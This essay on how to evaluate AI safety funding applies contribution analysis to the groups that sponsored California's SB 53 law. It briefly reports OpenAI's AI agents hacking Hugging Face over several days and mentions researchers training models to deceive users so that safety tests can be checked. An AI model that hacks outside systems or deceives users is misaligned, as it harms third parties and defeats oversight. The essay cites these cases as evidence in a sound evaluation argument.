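A defeat can mislead evaluators as much as a victory can. In a Democratic primary in New York, Public First spent about $15 million on Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who then pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation, Fortune (2026) reported. Leading the Future won on the election result, but its opponents got much of what they wanted if Lasher keeps his pledge. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan. To find out whether he did so because of the money spent for and against Bores, an evaluator could ask his staff and check their answer against his earlier speeches.

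A win record may still have effects of its own. Molly White thinks much of the cryptocurrency groups' power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of them. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the AI industry's money after its losses. If they are right, a safety group could influence a bill in 2027 through its reputation for winning elections, even if it had little effect on the results. The group would then have contributed to the bill, and an evaluator would have to look for evidence of this in how legislators behaved after the election.

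### How AI safety differs from aid

Aid evaluators can count infant deaths or jobs, even when they cannot say who deserves credit. Most AI safety groups ultimately care about whether the world avoids a catastrophe. Nobody has observed that final outcome, and observing it would hardly help evaluators judge a programme's effect. Suppose an evaluator is 50 per cent confident that a programme cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 9 per cent, and otherwise thinks it had no effect. If no catastrophe happens, the evaluator's confidence should rise only to 50.3 per cent, because that outcome had a 91 per cent chance if the programme worked and a 90 per cent chance if it didn't.

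Many important decisions are also confidential. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. Only a few people inside those companies know whether a test ever delayed or changed a model, and they have commercial reasons to be discreet. Patton's team had the same difficulty with Supreme Court justices, although the justices publish their reasons.

AI safety also changes faster than evaluators can study it. Coefficient Giving recently approved a first grant of $10 million, for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. One case study in the Ethiopian evaluation took about 25 days. The 2024 MATS survey covers people who trained in 2023 or earlier, when the programme was much smaller. By the time somebody has studied today's cohorts properly, funders will have spent several times as much on later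 ones.

Finally, many groups depend on the same few funders. MATS, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and Epoch AI have all received money from Coefficient Giving. An evaluator who wants an informed opinion of one group will often ask people who hope for a grant from the same funder or who know the group's staff well. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving discloses in his letter that his wife works at MATS. Such disclosures help readers but don't make an evaluator independent.

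Double counting also happens when groups share a funder. A researcher who trains at MATS, joins Apollo and then moves to a company's safety team can appear in the results of all three. A funder that funds several of the groups could avoid this by commissioning one evaluation of the whole path and counting each person once.

### Where claims can be tested

Much of what AI safety groups claim is about intermediate outcomes, which evaluators have methods to assess. The table traces two causal chains, one through research and one through law, to the point where they meet.

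| Link | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| Training leads people into AI safety jobs | Careers of applicants just above and just below the cut-off |
| Safety tests lead a company to change a model | Dated drafts of release decisions, and interviews with staff who opposed the change |
| A campaign leads legislators to adopt a proposal, as in California's SB 53 | Successive texts of the bill, and aides' accounts of where the wording came from |
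| Changed models and laws lower the risk of catastrophe | Mostly argument, with some support from experiments and smaller incidents |

The first row is what Mayne called direct influence, and the middle two extend into indirect influence. A vaccination programme can safely end its evaluation at either level because trials have already shown that vaccines prevent disease. AI safety groups cannot, because no trials have shown that their results reduce the risk from AI. A group can show that its alumni have found jobs, but whether this reduces the risk depends on arguments that informed people dispute.

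AI safety funders and groups do not agree on one theory of change. Coefficient Giving writes that it has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and it spreads its grants over work that seems useful in many possible futures. This is a reasonable way to spend money under uncertainty, but it means an evaluator has no overall causal chain to check and needs a separate one for each grant.

Evaluators can get some evidence about the last link. Researchers can train a model to deceive its users and see whether a safety test catches it. Smaller accidents that happen before large ones also provide evidence. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face over several days, and Coefficient Giving notes that Redwood Research's chief scientist helped with an independent investigation. An evaluator could check whether companies that adopted a given safeguard had fewer incidents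 of this kind afterwards. The count would be hard to interpret, because a company that watches its systems more closely will also find more incidents, and a safeguard that stops careless agents may not stop a more capable system that hides what it is doing.

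## A contribution analysis of a California AI law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest developers of *frontier* AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. In *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), Economic Security California Action called the signing the end of a "multi-year campaign" led by the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, and three advocacy groups: Economic Security California Action itself, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The groups were the bill's *sponsors*, California's term for outside organisations that formally back a bill and work on it with its author.

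Funders of these groups will want to know whether the claim is true. There was only one such law, so nobody can compare it with similar laws that had no sponsors. But California's legislature publishes an analysis of a bill for each committee hearing, so outsiders can see what changed between drafts.

### What to ask

Mayne's method begins by defining the question. Here there are three, as in the evaluation of the aid coalition MFAN. They are whether the sponsors helped to bring about a frontier AI law in 2025, whether they influenced what it contained, and whether they changed what companies did afterwards, and the evidence for each is different.

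The analysis stops at what companies and the state have done under the law, because three organised groups could plausibly affect one state bill, but nobody could detect their effect on the risk of a catastrophe. A funder deciding whether to renew a grant needs to know which of these claims are more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than proof.

### From a veto to a signature

Wiener gave his account in a podcast, *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). A few years earlier, people he trusted at AI labs and start-ups had invited him to a series of dinners. They worried that safety depended on promises that companies were free to break. He published an outline of a bill in 2023 and the full bill, SB 1047, in early 2024.

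SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. According to Senator Scott Wiener, its sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reports that the legislature passed the bill, but that 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition.

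Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe but asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He then convened a working group of experts to advise on those rules. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Wiener recalls that two of the three had opposed the bill.

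The dates below come mainly from the committee analyses and from *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 March | The working group publishes a draft report and invites comments |
| 8 April | A Senate committee hears SB 53, which so far covers only whistleblowers and a public computing centre |
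| 17 June | The working group publishes its final report |
| Early July | The US Senate votes 99–1 to drop a measure that would have barred state AI laws |
| 9 July | Wiener announces that SB 53 will also require safety plans and incident reports |
| 16 July | An Assembly committee proposes yearly outside audits from 2030 |
| 5 September | Amendments remove the audits and narrow much else |
| 8 September | Anthropic endorses the bill |
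| 12–13 September | The Assembly passes it 57–7 and the Senate 29–8 |
| 29 September | Newsom signs it |

Anthropic was the only large AI company to publicly support SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as already compliant. Google took no public position, and Meta set up a super PAC to resist regulation. The main trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further.

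### The sponsors' theory of change

The sponsors have not published a theory of change, but their actions suggest one with five links.

1. After the veto, the groups back a second bill. This matters if Wiener needed partners to try again.
2. They help to turn the governor's report into legal text. This matters if Wiener's office lacked the time or expertise.
3. They defend the main provisions in the final bargaining. This matters if Wiener consulted them before giving anything up.
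4. Their wider coalition shows legislators and the governor that the bill has support, and it becomes law.
5. Companies publish their plans and report incidents. This requires companies to comply, and the legal definitions to cover the incidents that matter.

The groups wanted different things from the bill. When the Assembly passed it, Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) emphasised CalCompute, the planned public computing centre for researchers and start-ups. The Secure AI Project talked more about catastrophic risk. A full evaluation would need a second causal chain for CalCompute, which still needed funding from the legislature.

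The likely causal package has five parts: an author willing to try again, organised sponsors, a report that gave the governor grounds to sign, a text narrow enough to calm the opposition, and a Congress that left states free to act. Anthropic's endorsement may also belong in the package, although the Assembly's margin suggests the bill had the votes without it. The sponsors were a contributory cause only if the other four parts would not have been enough without them.

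### Would the governor's report have been enough?

A good deal of evidence favours this rival explanation. Wiener says he put the two least controversial pieces of SB 1047 into the new bill and waited for the report before considering more. The expansion came three weeks after the report's final version. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light". Without the report, Newsom would have found it harder to explain why he signed a bill in 2025 similar to the one he had vetoed in 2024.

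But the report endorsed no particular bill, and someone still had to write one. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) considered SB 53, with the same three sponsors, in April, two months before the final report. New York's legislature passed a stricter frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, without such a report from its governor. So the report probably explains the timing and form of SB 53 better than it explains why there was a bill to expand.

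Both Wiener and Encode credited the report for the July amendments. Encode AI (2025) said the amendments would "codify" the report's recommendations. This is weak evidence that the report shaped the amendments, because both needed Newsom's signature and would have praised his experts whether or not the experts had supplied the ideas.

### Did industry shape the text?

Industry's influence is the best documented part of the story. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the cuts made since July and says they were made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. In process tracing, the committee's explanation is a smoking gun, because a committee would be unlikely to write that if the opposition had been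 irrelevant.

The registered opposition also shrank. The September analysis lists five opponents and four groups that opposed the bill unless amended, compared with 165 opponents of SB 1047, though it notes that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the cuts. It wrote in its letter of support that the requirements would formalise practices that it and several rivals already followed.

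This rival explanation weakens a claim about the law's content far more than a claim about its existence. If industry got provisions removed from a bill that the sponsors had helped to bring forward, both influenced the result. The trade groups also did not get everything they wanted. They disliked the revenue threshold for the main duties, but legislators raised it instead of removing it.

Nobody has said publicly who made which cut. Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics took part in the discussions, and that Anthropic gave technical help. When the paper asked who had edited individual lines, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions".

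### Would Wiener have acted anyway?

Wiener had been working on the subject since 2023, and he traces his interest to engineers and founders, not to the sponsors. He already had experience fighting technology companies from writing California's net neutrality law. In the podcast he credits the working group and several colleagues but does not name any of the three sponsors. He might have left them out because the interviewers asked mostly about the law, so the omission is only weak evidence against the sponsors' contribution.

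The two rival explanations are harder to dismiss together than separately. Wiener's office had already written SB 1047, and the governor's report showed it what to keep, so it is not obvious what else the office needed. The best candidates are technical advice during the rushed weeks of September and a coalition that one senator's office would struggle to assemble. The committee's list of supporters has 56 entries, including trade unions, parents' groups and the University of California. Three of the entries are Encode under different names, so the list counts some support more than once.

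### Following the words from draft to draft

If the sponsors shaped the law, some provision should match something they had asked for. The table compares their earlier bill, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), and two versions of SB 53. The July version includes the changes that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed in its analysis of 16 July.

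| Provision | SB 1047 | Governor's report | SB 53 in July | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | "Safety and security protocol", with a duty to prevent harm | Developers should disclose risks and safeguards | "Safety and security protocol", published | "Frontier AI framework", published |
| Outside audits | Yes | Favours independent evaluation | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Incident reports | Yes, on different terms | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Within 15 days, including any theft of a model | Within 15 days, but theft counts only if somebody is hurt |
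| Whistleblowers | Employees | Protection for more than reports of lawbreaking | Employees and contractors | Employees with safety duties |
| Size of company for the main duties | Model cost over $100 million to train | Warns against thresholds based on company size | Revenue over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million |

The phrase "safety and security protocol" shows that the July text derives from SB 1047, which two of the three sponsors had backed. But Wiener wrote both bills and could have reused the phrase on his own. The sponsors' joint letter in April is also weak evidence of their influence. It argued that AI staff would be the first to notice a danger and that their contracts might stop them from speaking, but the whistleblower clause was already in the bill.

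The audit requirement is more informative. SB 1047 included audits, the report favoured independent checks, and the July draft included audits, but the September text did not. The sponsors and the report together could not keep the provision in the bill, so neither had decisive control over the text. The revenue threshold is further evidence of this, because the final law does what the report had warned against. Trade groups quoted that warning in their letter of opposition.

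The public record does show the origin of one change. The July draft defined a catastrophe as more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. At a hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked Wiener why the number was so high, and the final text uses 50. The record contains no similar exchange that would help an evaluator trace a change to the sponsors.

### What the law has done so far

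Anthropic was the first large company to publish a compliance plan for SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), and did so before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The link from the law to safety plans therefore held in at least one case, although Anthropic had already been publishing a similar policy voluntarily.

The incident-reporting requirement did badly in its first serious test. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local also reports that Bauer-Kahan found it "unclear" whether any company was complying with the law. The September cuts to the bill may be why the hack did not qualify. In July the bill covered a loss of control that damaged money or property, but the final text covers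 only death and injury. Under the earlier wording, OpenAI might have had to report the hack, depending on whether Hugging Face's losses counted as damage.

The state has since returned to the ideas it dropped. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one new law that creates a voluntary scheme for accredited auditors and another that sets up a register of auditors from 2029. On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to recommend rules on compulsory independent checks, shutdown switches and wider incident reporting. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53. The hack is a more obvious cause of these developments than anything the sponsors did in 2025, though their earlier bill gave legislators ideas to return to.

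The law may also have influenced other states. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 inspired the frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois. Their lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead author of the governor's report, so he has some interest in that conclusion. The claim needs qualifying for New York, because its legislature passed the RAISE Act before California passed SB 53. California's example can have affected only what New York's governor and legislators did afterwards.

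A draft order by President Trump called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Moses reports that a federal litigation task force is targeting California's AI laws. If a court struck SB 53 down, the sponsors would still have contributed to its passage, but a funder would value that contribution less.

### The evidence for each link

| Link | Evidence in the public record | Test it meets | Strength |
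|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors back a second bill | They promised on the day of the veto to keep working, and the April analysis names all three groups | Hoop test, passed | Strong that they took part, weak that Wiener needed them |
| Sponsors help to write the text | Wording from SB 1047 returns in July | Straw in the wind | Weak, since Wiener wrote both bills |
| Sponsors defend the provisions | Wiener's spokesman says advocacy groups took part in the talks | Hoop test, passed | Weak, since the audits fell and nobody has named a provision they saved |
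| Coalition helps the bill to become law | 56 entries on the list of supporters, large majorities, a signature | Straw in the wind | Weak to moderate, since opposition had also shrunk |
| Companies publish and report | One early compliance plan, and a major hack below the reporting threshold | Hoop test, passed for plans and failed for the hack | Moderate, and unfavourable on incidents |

On this record, the three sponsors were probably a contributory cause of California's having a frontier AI law in 2025, because they backed Wiener's second attempt from an early stage and supplied much of its organised support. The record does not show that they wrote any particular provision, or that the law would have failed without them. Economic Security California Action's statement that the groups led the campaign with Wiener is compatible with the record but claims more than the record shows.

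### What only private evidence could settle

Dated emails between the groups and Wiener's office would be much stronger evidence than press releases. A clause that first appears in a sponsor's email and then in the July draft would be smoking-gun evidence of the sponsor's influence. Successive drafts from the first week of September could show whether the sponsors resisted the cuts and whether they kept anything in the bill.

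Documents matter more than memories here. Wiener told San Francisco Public Press on 17 September 2025, within two weeks of the main amendments, that he could not recall many of the details. He has since run for Congress on his AI record, and the sponsors use theirs to raise money. An evaluator should therefore first interview people who gain nothing from crediting the groups, such as Newsom's legislative aides and the negotiators for TechNet, one of the trade groups. The aides could say whether the coalition's letters came up when the governor was deciding, and the negotiators could say which provisions the sponsors refused to trade away.

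Staff at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund are also worth interviewing, because the group sponsored SB 1047 but does not appear among the supporters of SB 53, and they may know what changed between the campaigns. Other safety groups on the list could be asked whether they would have sponsored SB 53 if Encode or the Secure AI Project had declined. If one of them was ready to do so, the sponsors still contributed, but their absence would have changed little.

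The sponsors may also have influenced the law in a way not covered by the five links. The working group invited comments on its draft report, and at least one industry body, the AI Alliance, sent some. If the sponsors also commented and the final report adopted one of their suggestions, they would deserve part of the credit given to the report in rival explanations. An evaluator could check this by comparing the March draft and the June final report with the sponsors' comments.

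### The same case from the other four positions

Howard White would say that the case has no comparison group, so nobody can measure the sponsors' effect. The nearest comparison is SB 1047. Wiener and two of the three sponsors worked on both bills, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed the later one. Their presence cannot explain the difference, so it must come from something that changed, such as the report, the narrower text or the new sponsor. This doesn't show that the sponsors were unnecessary, since a bill may need them and still fail.

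Experiments on lobbying can limit estimates of how much the sponsors' coalition affected the Assembly vote. If the coalition had moved the Assembly by 12 percentage points, the largest effect Bergan found for constituents' calls, it would have added about 10 votes in the 80-member chamber. Without those votes, the bill would still have had 47, more than the 41 it needed. So if the coalition was decisive, it was probably through its effect on Wiener or Newsom, not on the floor vote.

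A process tracer would assign a probability to the contribution claim. Suppose the evaluator starts at 0.5 and judges three pieces of evidence roughly as follows.

| Evidence | Chance if the sponsors contributed | Chance if they only lent their names | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three were sponsors before the bill expanded | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Advocacy groups took part in the September talks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
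| Wiener's interview names none of them | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

Multiplying the ratios gives odds of about 2.1 to 1, or a confidence of 0.68. Sponsors normally attend such talks, so the second piece of evidence adds little to the first. Lowering its ratio to 1.1 reduces confidence to 0.61. An email containing text that later became law might have a ratio of 15, which would raise confidence to about 0.96. The public record therefore supports a conclusion of "probably" but not much more, and an evaluator with a week available should use it to look for such an email.

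Evaluators who judge advocates by their skill would learn more from this case, because it includes a defeat. On the day of the veto, the sponsors of SB 1047 promised to continue, and within about six months two of them were backing a much smaller bill with a new partner. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project described the disclosure rules as "evidence-generating policy", which answers the governor's complaint about a lack of evidence. This looks like the adaptability that Teles and Schmitt want funders to reward.

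The evidence can also be read less favourably to the groups. By Wiener's account, the decision to start small and wait for the report was his own. The bill that passed had lost its audits, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaints about how late amendments affected protections for staff. Accepting those losses may have been good judgement about what Newsom would sign, or it may have been weak bargaining. A grant officer could now tell which if they had asked the groups in June 2025 which provisions they would give up, and in what order.

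Anyone who wants a share of the credit would have to invent a rule for dividing it. Newsom could have stopped the law alone, and perhaps Wiener could have too, so a simple comparison with and without each man would give each 100 per cent. Splitting the credit equally among the five parts of the causal package would give the sponsors 20 per cent. Counting the three sponsor groups separately would make seven parts and raise their share to 43 per cent, although the campaign was the same.

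A funder choosing its next grant could estimate how much the money would raise the chance of restoring the audits in 2027, without dividing up the credit. Newsom's order, the hack and OpenAI's change of position have probably raised that chance already, so the audits might now be restored without much more work from the sponsors.
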